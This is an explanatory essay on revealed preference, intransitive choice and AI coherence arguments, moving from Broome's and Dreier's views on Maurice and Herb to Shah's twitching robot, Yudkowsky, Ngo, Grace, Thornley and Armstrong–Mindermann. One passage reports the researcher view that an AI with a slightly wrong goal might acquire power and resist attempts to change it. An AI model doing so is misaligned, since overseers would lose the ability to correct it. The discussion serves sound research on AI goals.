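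In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz raises the same difficulty from the observer's side. An observer sees an act, such as someone taking an apple and leaving a banana. To learn about her preferences, he has to interpret the act as a choice between goods, which he can do in many ways. She may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for Schwarz, or like to take whatever is on the left. She may even prefer taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana. If the observer includes every detail in case it matters to her, no option will appear in two different choices, and he won't be able to use what she does today to predict what she will do tomorrow.

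Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about bundles of commodities. They would then classify someone who took the apple to leave the banana for a friend as preferring apples. Schwarz thinks the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what people value, and he says he knows of no good solution.

False beliefs cause another problem. A thirsty person knows that one of two cups contains water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which. She takes the petrol, although she does not prefer petrol to water. Thoma suggests that the description of her options should be consistent with what she believes about them. Schwarz objects that "taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" already seem to meet that condition, since she knows that those are her options.

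He suggests starting with a description that doesn't depend on who is right, such as "taking the cup on the left". The observer can then work out the act's outcome in each situation you consider possible. You took the left-hand cup because you thought it very likely to contain water, so the choice no longer suggests a taste for petrol. This accounts for your beliefs, but the observer still has to decide which features of the outcomes matter to you.

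### Broome's rule

In *Weighing Goods*, Broome limits which differences let us count one outcome as two. Two outcomes are distinct if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and he calls such a difference a *justifier*. If it really would be cowardly for Maurice to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, that makes the outcome worse, so we may list staying at home as two outcomes. The mere presence of Volkswagen on the list of shares doesn't make Fiat a better or worse purchase, so we may list buying Fiat as only one, and Herb's preferences remain cyclic.

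In Broome's second version, we may split outcomes however we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. Herb could then distinguish two kinds of Fiat purchase, but he would have to give both the same utility, *f*. If *r* and *v* are the utilities of Renault and Volkswagen, his choices require *f* > *r* > *v* > *f*, which is impossible.

Critics object that this brings values into a theory that was supposed to be purely formal. To apply the rule, we have to say that certain preferences are irrational in themselves, which a moderate Humean can't accept. Broome agrees, and his argument is meant to show this. He concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean allows any pattern of preferences.

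The rule is harder to apply when the reason is less respectable than cowardice. In a variation Filipović describes, Maurice expects to spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to go and see some. The feeling is real and arises only when he has turned down mountaineering, so it could remove the cycle in the same way. If feeling silly is a justifier, it isn't obvious why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat next to Volkswagen isn't one too. If it isn't a justifier, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that would spoil his holiday. Filipović adds that we seem to need to know whether the preference is rational before we can say whether the difference counts, but the rule was supposed to help us decide whether the preference is rational.

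We can fault Herb, as Filipović first describes him, without deciding which feelings are respectable. His only objective is a higher return, and Fiat shares will pay the same return whatever else was on offer, so by his own standard the two kinds of Fiat purchase are equally good. Maurice has no comparable aim that makes his two stays at home equal. But this argument works only if Herb has a single aim. If he would happily accept a lower return to avoid a purchase he hates, we must either accept his preferences or say, with Broome, that nobody should care about such a thing.

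Broome's rule is also a poor guide for someone who only wants to predict what Herb will buy, because an agent can care about differences that no rational person would care about. Herb's choices depend on which shares are next to each other, and an observer who doesn't record this will keep getting the predictions wrong.

### Preferences that no choice can reveal

In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier suggested judging Maurice by his own preferences instead of by what it is rational to prefer. If Maurice really does distinguish two ways of staying at home, his preferences must cover more than the three choices we have seen. Four outcomes make six pairs, and the offers he received account for only three of them. The ranking also requires him to prefer:

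- home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering
- Rome to home, having turned down mountaineering
- home, having turned down Rome, to home, having turned down mountaineering

Offering Maurice all three holidays can reveal the middle preference, since it puts Rome alongside a cowardly stay at home. No choice can reveal the other two. Whenever mountaineering is on offer, staying at home means turning it down, so Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and a stay at home for which he turned down only Rome. Nor can an offer include both kinds of stay at home, because one exists only if mountaineering is available and the other only if it isn't.

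A scented apple keeps its scent whatever it is offered with, so a dealer can offer it alongside a plain one. Maurice's case is different because what he turns down by staying home depends on what else he is offered.

We might test his ranking by having a friend ask Maurice whether she should suggest Rome or the mountains. With the utilities above, he should ask for the Rome invitation, because he could then stay at home with utility 4, while the other invitation would give him at most 2. But asking a friend not to suggest the mountains is also a way of avoiding them, and he may find that just as cowardly. If he asked for the mountaineering invitation, we couldn't tell whether his ranking was wrong or whether our question had changed the outcome.

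Dreier thinks Maurice can find out by imagining that staying at home wasn't cowardly and asking himself whether he would then prefer it to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he would still rather go mountaineering, the redescription hasn't removed the intransitivity. And if he had never noticed his cycle, or noticed it and didn't care what he was turning down, Dreier would call him irrational. Transitivity would then rule something out again, but only if we also consider preferences that Maurice can't act on.

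An experimenter may be able to get closer than this if the outcome depends on cowardice rather than on the menu itself. Suppose Maurice has just received a medal for rescuing a swimmer, and no longer thinks that a weekend at home could make him a coward. He can now choose between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice, and if his explanation is right, he should stay at home. The test isn't perfect, because the medal might also make him feel braver about mountains. There is no equivalent experiment for Herb, because "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" refers only to the menu, so we can't change what bothers him without changing the menu.

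Sen's guest is easier to test than either of them. Suppose she can sit at one of two tables, one with a single apple and the other with two. If she cares about leaving something for the people she sits with, she should sit at the second table and take an apple. She would then have chosen an apple that leaves another behind over one that doesn't, and both were available when she came into the room.

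Dreier's proposal also has trouble excluding Herb. As Filipović points out, Herb may well say that he would prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to both Volkswagen and Fiat-next-to-Volkswagen. He then has all the preferences that Dreier asks for, but the purchases he can actually choose are no less circular.

Mamou objects that people can fail the test even when their choices have a good explanation, or pass it for the wrong reason. Mauricette loves skiing, so she might not prefer staying home after turning down Rome to going mountaineering. She would fail if we asked her Maurice's question, although her choices make as much sense as his. Mamou then imagines Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that the relief of not being homesick in Rome would mean more to her than skiing. Alanis would pass, even though her cycle comes from her feelings about Rome and has nothing to do with turning down mountaineering.

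Dreier could reply that we should ask about every pair. Mamou thinks this would demand too much of the chooser. If we split each of three holidays by which of the other two the person turned down, we get six outcomes and 15 pairs, and only three of those pairs can be real offers. With ten holidays there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs, and the person would have to imagine all but 45 of them.

### Who decides what is on the list?

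Mamou holds that decision theory takes the description of the outcomes as given and assumes, as Gustafsson does with his final outcomes, that this description leaves out nothing the agent cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if home, Rome and mountaineering are a complete list of his outcomes, but rational if a complete list has four. Mamou thinks we need a separate theory to choose between the two lists.

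Filipović replies that this won't help if the agent's own interests determine what goes on the list. Whatever made Herb rank Fiat in two different places will also be a reason for him to list it twice, so everyone would pass. The reply is less damaging if the agent has to fix the list in advance. Maurice could tell us before we make any offers that he cares about boredom, fear and cowardice, and we could hold him to that when we add a fourth holiday. Herb would have to say beforehand how he feels about Fiat when both Renault and Volkswagen are available, a case his two labels don't cover.

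It might seem that we could avoid the whole problem by giving "staying at home" an average value. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory lets us do this. If C means that staying at home would be cowardly, the value of home is

V(home) = P(C | home) × V(home and C) + P(not C | home) × V(home and not C).

If each case is equally likely, the utilities above make home worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, between Rome at 3 and mountaineering at 2. That ranking is transitive, but it implies that Maurice will choose Rome over home and home over mountaineering, and he does the opposite both times. The average would be useful only if he had to decide before he knew the alternative. Mamou discusses Jeffrey's theory for this reason and concludes that it doesn't settle which description Maurice should use.

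### Leaving home as one outcome

Filipović prefers to keep the three original outcomes and accept that Maurice's preferences are both intransitive and rational. On this view, an outcome can include only details that stay true of it whatever else is on offer. That still allows many details, such as where money came from. In Dreier's example, a stolen $100 and a $100 gift are different outcomes, because how someone got the money doesn't depend on what they could have had instead. A scent could be included for the same reason, but having turned down mountaineering could not, since that depends on mountaineering having been on offer.

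This approach has the advantage that people can choose and exchange the outcomes, which a money pump requires. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a dealer a little to swap it for Rome, and then a little more to stay at home. The dealer then offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with.

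The four-outcome ranking is transitive, but it doesn't protect him from losing money. His utility, ignoring the small payments, goes from 2 to 3 to 4 as he makes the first two swaps. The dealer's new offer lowers it to 1, and the last swap brings it back to 2. The limit on paid trades for a hidden feature of a fruit doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the dealer can't make the fruit worse by offering another one.

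Broome doesn't count this as evidence that Maurice is irrational. He compares the dealer to someone who "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović answers that the dealer hasn't stolen anything and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't. If the reason to have transitive preferences is that they protect us from such dealers, we can't use that reason to defend transitivity among outcomes described this finely.

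Maurice could still escape by refusing the second swap, if he decides that exchanging a mountaineering trip for a weekend at home is just as cowardly when he Swaps it for Rome first. Whether staying home is cowardly would then depend on what he has turned down at any point, so he would need to describe the whole series of trades.

Filipović suggests that he instead accept the first option he finds good enough. If all three holidays are acceptable, he will never start paying for swaps. But he may spend a frightening week on a mountain because that invitation arrived first, when he would rather have gone to Rome. On how much the danger matters in practice, Filipović cites a 2016 review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig. The review covered more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them as money pumps. Filipović grants that this doesn't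 refute the money-pump argument.

Baumann accepts some intransitive preferences but requires transitivity of people who judge their options by a single criterion. His example is Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Baumann calls Kurt irrational but defends Fred, whose choice of lunch depends on both taste and price.

An observer who saw only three choices from each of them couldn't tell which was which, but he could remove price as a factor by offering to pay for Fred's lunch. Fred should then rank saltimbocca first, spaghetti second and pizza last. If Kurt's fruit is already free, the observer has no price to remove.

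## The twitching robot: can any behaviour be called utility maximisation?

If the description of an outcome can include what someone turned down, it can also include everything else that has ever happened. Each outcome is then a complete history of the world, and no history occurs twice. Any behaviour will fit some utility function over these histories. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) with a robot that only twitches.

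### A utility function for twitching

Suppose the robot twitches its arm left or right once a second. Its *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history so far. We can give utility 1 to every complete history in which the robot always follows its policy, and 0 to all others. If the robot runs for three seconds and its policy produces left, right, right, that sequence has utility 1 and the other seven possible sequences have utility 0.

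The robot always produces a history with utility 1, which is the highest possible, so it maximises this function. This holds even in an unpredictable world. The robot follows its policy whether or not a cat walks past, so its expected utility is still 1. If a random number generator drives the arm, we can count its numbers as part of the history.

Shah scores each action separately, giving 1 unit for every action that matches the policy. This usually favours the same behaviour as scoring the whole history, but it can favour a different one if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. For example, the policy might be to twitch once, then press the off switch, then twitch every second if the robot is still on. Following this policy earns 2 units, but a robot that skipped the off switch and then twitched eight more times would earn 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. Scoring the whole history avoids the problem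 because one wrong action reduces the utility to 0.

We had to know the policy before we could write the function, so the function can't help us predict what the robot will do. If an observer has seen ten twitches, there are 1,024 possible sequences for the next ten, and for each one he can write a utility function that also fits the ten he has seen. Beatriz also explained her trades at the market after making them, but once we know she wants fruit that lasts more than a week, we can predict what she'll do with a ripe plum. The robot's function represents its behaviour but doesn't describe a mechanism behind it.

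The same construction works for a rock. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez points out that every object perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. He agrees with Shah that this doesn't make the object goal-directed. But he argues that if it's a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. For example, someone who knows only that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen, even in a position that is new to the program. Modelling a rock as a maximiser gives no similar help in predicting its behaviour.

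A robot could also twitch because twitching is its goal. One robot's motor might follow random numbers, while another robot plans its actions to twitch as many times as possible. They might look identical until their batteries ran low. If there were a charger across the room, the second robot would go to it, while the first would keep twitching until its battery ran out.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule out the robot's utility function. As Shah explains, most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only what happened learns nothing about how the agent would choose between lotteries. The observer can rank the history that occurred above all the others, and that ranking is transitive. The agent might still have incoherent preferences over histories, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A if it were offered them in pairs. But only one history ever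 happens, so the agent's behaviour can't reveal the cycle.

### Must an intelligent machine have goals?

AI researchers argue about the robot because of what it implies about the risks of advanced AI. If people could notice a very intelligent system wasting money or energy, the system could presumably notice too, and would stop if the waste was worth fixing. It would therefore look coherent to us, and we could model it as maximising expected utility.

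Many researchers also think that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. A system with a slightly wrong goal might therefore acquire power and resist attempts to change it.

Shah accepts that an intelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, but he points out that the same is true of the twitching robot, which would not take over the world, and of an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". In his view, the familiar dangers come from systems that pursue goals or explicitly maximise a reward, and the theorems don't imply that an AI will do either.

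One could object that such agents aren't intelligent. Shah answers that an agent could model the world accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes, without using any of that knowledge to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent. But we can't derive that from the mathematics of utility, because it is a fact about the people who build AI.

He makes a similar point about small errors in a utility function. Suppose we score every history 0 or 1 and mistakenly give a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. Maximising this slightly wrong function wouldn't cause a catastrophe. An error about something more general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, could be much worse. He also expects that a system with a utility function written explicitly into it would usually pursue goals, because the function would have to be fairly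 simple.

### Alice's missing apples

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, is one of the best-known defenders of coherence arguments. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he judges whether an agent is incoherent by what it wastes. One of his examples is Alice, who makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 |
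| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

She bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold two oranges, one for two apples and the other for three. If she had refused every trade, she would have the same number of oranges and three more apples. She followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. This is true no matter how much she values oranges, as long as she would rather have more apples.

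Yudkowsky also describes Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays for a treatment that costs $600,000 per life and turns down one that costs $200,000, he could save more lives by moving the money. If moving money between treatments can't save more lives, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, at least when each treatment is a small part of his budget.

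The price may exist only in our description of Robert's choices. If he accepts every option under $500,000 per life, rejects every option over $600,000 and has none in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Yudkowsky says that none of this proves there is a dollar figure in Robert's head.

He also acknowledges that "you can prefer some particular apples to other particular apples". If Alice ended up with five scented apples, she may have gained from her trades. An observer could check this by offering to reverse the trades.

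Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives a similar example. A traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and spends a lot of money on taxis between them. The money is wasted only if the traveller cares about having money and being in a particular city, and not about the journey. We need a sensible list of outcomes before we can say that Alice or the traveller has wasted anything.

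The way developers train AI gives us some reason to expect that such a list will apply. If they score a system on what it achieves, it will score lower when it spends resources travelling in circles, so training will tend to remove that behaviour. This seems to me the most convincing way to fill the gap that Shah found, but it relies on a claim about how people train AI and applies only to waste that affects the score.

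### States and histories

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined what it would mean for a real agent's behaviour to be incoherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to hypothetical preferences at a single moment, but real agents make one choice after another. Ngo considered two ways to extend the idea of coherence to such agents. An agent might have preferences over *states* (snapshots of the world at one moment) or over *trajectories* (everything that happens from beginning to end).

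In his version of the travel example, someone pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go to Berkeley, and $50 more to return to San Francisco. A traveller with preferences over states has paid $150 to end up in the same place, but one with preferences over trajectories may just have wanted a round trip.

Preferences over states leave out many ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not be enough to tell whether she has succeeded, because there might be no record of who read the book in earlier years. Similarly, someone who wants to play a whole song wouldn't achieve that by playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

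If we allow preferences over trajectories, any observed behaviour is coherent, including the twitching robot's. Ngo thought this was a decisive objection to using such preferences to predict that advanced AI will look coherent.

He didn't think that using states would solve the problem either. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey, so the state isn't the same. An agent that is indifferent between all states could also do anything at all. And when an agent doesn't know exactly what its actions will do, we can often explain its choices by assuming it has strange beliefs.

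We can find incoherence only if we ignore differences that people usually consider unimportant, such as the exact timing of rustling leaves, and assume that the agent has reasonable beliefs and isn't indifferent to nearly everything. Ngo concluded that it would be better to ask directly whether a system is goal-directed, even though that is a matter of judgement.

### Merging histories

One commenter on Ngo's post tried to save the argument by grouping together trajectories that no *optimisation process* in our world is likely to distinguish. An optimisation process is anything that systematically favours some results over others, such as natural selection, a business, or an algorithm that trains an AI.

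Presumably none of these cares whether the robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-right. Both sequences then belong to the same group and must have the same utility, so we can no longer use a function that singles out the robot's own twitches. Broome's rule would also exclude that function, since it isn't rational to prefer one pointless twitch to another.

Twitching doesn't make the robot incoherent. If its utility function assigns the same value to every sequence of twitches, any sequence maximises it. But twitching also runs down the battery, and many people and businesses care about electricity. If the robot could have stayed still, a utility function that fits its behaviour must assign a flat battery at least as much value as a full one.

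We can test whether the robot prefers a flat battery by giving it a button that drains the battery immediately. A robot that did would press the button, whereas one driven by random numbers would press it only by accident. We still couldn't rule out that the robot is indifferent to its battery, unless we assumed that agents aren't indifferent to such things.

The proposal works less well for an agent whose senses are finer than its observers'. Suppose a warehouse robot can detect traces of ethylene, a gas that ripening fruit gives off. It pays a cent to swap an apple for an orange, then another cent to swap the orange for a different apple. The staff can't tell the two apples apart, but the robot may detect a difference in ethylene. If we group histories by what the staff can distinguish, the robot looks incoherent, and we have made the same mistake as someone who judges a blue tit's plumage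 by eye and misses the ultraviolet that other blue tits can see.

The commenter's rule avoids this mistake if the second apple will keep longer. The business that owns the warehouse cares about spoiled fruit, so histories with different amounts of spoilage belong to different groups, even if nobody can smell the difference beforehand.

Suppose the warehouse robot pays for a trace of scent that has no other consequences and that nobody else will ever detect. Whether the scent counts depends on whether the robot is an optimisation process. If it is, the apples are different and its trades may be coherent. But then someone could also describe the twitching robot as an optimisation process that favours exactly the twitches it makes. If neither robot counts as one, we'd call the warehouse robot incoherent just because nobody shares its interest in the scent.

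So we'd need to know which systems are optimisers before we could use the rule, but we were looking for coherence partly to find that out. Filipović made a similar complaint about Broome's rule.

We can get around this by interfering with the robots. If we move the scented apple to another shelf, block the usual route to it or raise its price a little, the warehouse robot should find another way to get it or pay the extra. If we hold the twitching robot's arm still during a left twitch, it will carry on with the next twitch without trying to replace the one it missed. I therefore count a difference between two options as one the agent distinguishes if the agent changes what it does to get one rather than the other. This test could miss preferences that the agent has no means of pursuing, but we can apply it without sharing the agent's senses.

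The limit on paid trades still applies to the warehouse robot, however good its sense of smell.

### What goes on inside

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) makes two objections to Shah's argument. First, coherence might make some behaviour more likely even if it doesn't rule any out. Second, an observer who can explain an agent's behaviour with a utility function hasn't shown that the agent's own preferences are coherent.

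She imagines an AI called Assistant-Bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than the original membership cost, and still can't attend the morning classes.

We could say that Assistant-Bot enjoys agreeing to things, or likes talking to the gym's sales bot. But suppose it really favours a gym membership for its user, a better membership, and more money in the user's account, but weighs them inconsistently in different comparisons. Grace argues that the system then has a reason to change, because it is giving away money it would rather keep. Its makers and users have a similar reason to fix it.

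Grace thinks an agent that corrects its own inconsistencies will usually end up much like it was before, only less conflicted. Suppose an agent is indifferent about buying a red ball whenever the price is between ten and fifteen blue ones. After it becomes more coherent, it might value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. It is much less likely to start valuing the precise sequence of trades it has already made. Since it would also waste less effort, she expects greater coherence to make agents more goal-directed on average.

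Some odd preferences would create no such pressure. An agent might value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. An observer who didn't record the day would see inconsistent prices, but the agent has nothing to correct. Its owner might still want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have got the same ball for $2 less.

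This argument depends on the agent having internal preferences that we can distinguish from its behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the disagreement.

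We can ask the couples what they want, but we don't know in general what would count as a preference inside an AI. Ngo objected that Grace doesn't define these internal preferences clearly. Grace suggests that they tend to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again describes them by behaviour. That is a problem if we only have a record of what the agent did. But if the agent is software, engineers can change what it perceives or alter one of its parts and see which choices change, much as researchers have done with monkeys choosing juice.

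Grace and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest. Grace starts with an agent that already has something like preferences and argues that those preferences will tend to become more coherent. Shah argued that we can't infer from intelligence alone that an agent has preferences at all. Grace accepts that the pressure towards coherence may not apply to a creature that merely tends to behave in certain ways. She doesn't know how strong it is in other cases, given that people have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years.

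### Avoiding losses without a utility function

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems that AI researchers had cited for the claim that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He finds that none of them establishes that claim.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book results do involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley doesn't count money-pump arguments as theorems, because they rest on further assumptions about how agents behave.

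He focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. The agent has a gap in its preferences, so no utility function can represent them.

A dealer could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The dealer offers the album for both, and the agent might accept. He then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent might accept that too, which would leave it a dollar poorer.

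Thornley points out that the agent can protect itself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg alone to the album. He argues that the policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can work out what it would do later.

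Alice could have used the same policy. After her second trade she had two apples and two oranges, which isn't clearly worse than the eight apples and one orange she started with. Her third trade left her with five apples and one orange, which is clearly worse than what she started with. If she had refused that trade, an observer would have needed to know how much she valued oranges to say that she had lost out.

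The policy can also make an agent look inconsistent. The agent may swap the album for the egg if it never had the extra dollar, but it will refuse the same swap if it gave up the egg and the dollar earlier. An observer who doesn't know about the earlier offer can't see why the choices differ.

We can represent this behaviour with a utility function over complete histories, as we can for the robot. This is consistent with Thornley's claim, which is that no utility function can represent the agent's preferences among the egg, the album, and the egg with a dollar. The gap in those preferences would remain even if we used the function over histories.

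### Maximiser or minimiser?

We may not be able to tell what an agent wants even if we know what it would choose in every situation. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They separate an agent's *reward function*, which gives the value of what happens, from its *planner*, the method that turns a reward function into behaviour. We see only the behaviour that the two produce together.

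Suppose someone always picks an apple over an orange or a pear, and an orange over a pear. Here are two explanations:

| Fruit | Reward for a maximiser | Reward for a minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | −3 |
| Orange | 2 | −2 |
| Pear | 1 | −1 |

The maximiser picks the fruit with the highest reward and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. Both take the apple from any menu that has one, and the orange from a menu of an orange and a pear. In a third explanation, the chooser has no reward function and follows the list "apple, orange, pear".

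If you want to bring the person some fruit, it matters which explanation is right. An apple is better for the maximiser and a pear is better for the minimiser, because −1 is the best reward available. If the third explanation is right, there is no reason to bring either. Rubinstein and Salant's man with the faulty "operating system", who always picks whatever makes him least happy, is a minimiser.

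If the two explanations have exactly opposite reward functions and exactly opposite planners, they predict the same choice every time, so none of the offers that exposed differences between fruit traders can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

Most of these pairs are absurd, but choosing the simplest is not a reliable way to find the right one. An explanation with a minimiser is barely longer than one with a maximiser, since it only adds a couple of minus signs.

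Simplicity also fails in a more serious way. Suppose the true account of a person's choices consists of a reward function and a long list of biases. We can calculate the person's whole policy from that account, so a description of the policy need not be much longer than the account itself. A short instruction then turns the policy into a pair, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "maximise a reward for following this policy".

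The second of these is the twitching robot's utility function. Such pairs can never be much more complicated than the true pair, and may well be simpler, because they don't have to separate what the person wants from the person's mistakes.

To choose between the pairs, we need assumptions that we can't get from behaviour alone. We could assume that people are roughly rational, which rules out the minimiser. But if we assume they are perfectly rational, we have to interpret every mistake as a preference. If a shopper chose the right-hand stockings because she mistakenly thought they were better made, we would say she preferred stockings from the right-hand end of the table.

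It helps to make assumptions about where mistakes come from. We might assume that people choose better when they are well informed and not in a hurry. The ten-cent offers to the stocking shopper relied on a similar assumption. We could also treat regret as evidence. If someone always picks apples and always says afterwards that a pear would have been nicer, the minimiser explanation becomes more plausible, provided the complaints are honest.

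We can also limit what rewards can depend on. If they can depend on the taste and price of fruit, but not on whether the chooser followed a particular policy, we exclude the robot's function. This still leaves both the maximiser and the minimiser, so we need an assumption about the planner as well. Looking inside the agent might help, but even if we found a value signal in its brain, we would need to know something about the signal's role to tell whether high values were good for the agent. These assumptions seem reasonable for people buying fruit, but they might be wrong for an unfamiliar machine.

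### When the same input gets different answers

Some researchers use "incoherence" to mean inconsistency between repeated attempts at the same task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that remains after averaging over many attempts, and *variance* is the part that comes from differences between attempts. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Incoherence grew as models spent longer reasoning or taking actions, while the effect of model size depended on the experiment. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the measure is weak evidence of whether a system pursues goals, and that a model can improve and still get a worse score. For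 example, if a model's error falls from 10 units to 4 while variance stays at 2 units, its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though it is no less consistent than before.

Hidden features can explain this variation even though the model gets exactly the same input each time, because a language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random. In the simplest method, it scores every candidate and chooses with the probabilities that the logit formula gives for those scores. Every such choice therefore fits a random utility model, with ε coming from the computer's random number generator.

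The random numbers are a hidden feature in the sense that they affect the choice but are missing from a record that lists only the input. An engineer who saved them could rerun the model and usually get the same answer, though rounding could occasionally change it. But the numbers would explain why the answers vary without showing that the model prefers any of them, just as a coin toss would explain why an indifferent shopper bought an orange.

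The text the model has already written is a more informative hidden feature. Each new word depends on the words before it, so two attempts that begin differently soon give the model different inputs. An experimenter could stop an attempt halfway and have the model finish it a hundred times from the same point. If those completions almost always reached the same answer, while fresh attempts varied widely, the first half of the text would explain most of the variation in answers, much as earlier meals explained some of the starlings' choices.

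The experimenter could test whether the model ranks the answers consistently by showing it two of them in a new conversation, in random order, and asking which is better. If it nearly always picked the same one, producing the other was probably a mistake by the model's own standard. If it picked each about half the time, it might be indifferent, have a gap in its preferences, or have no preferences about the answers at all.
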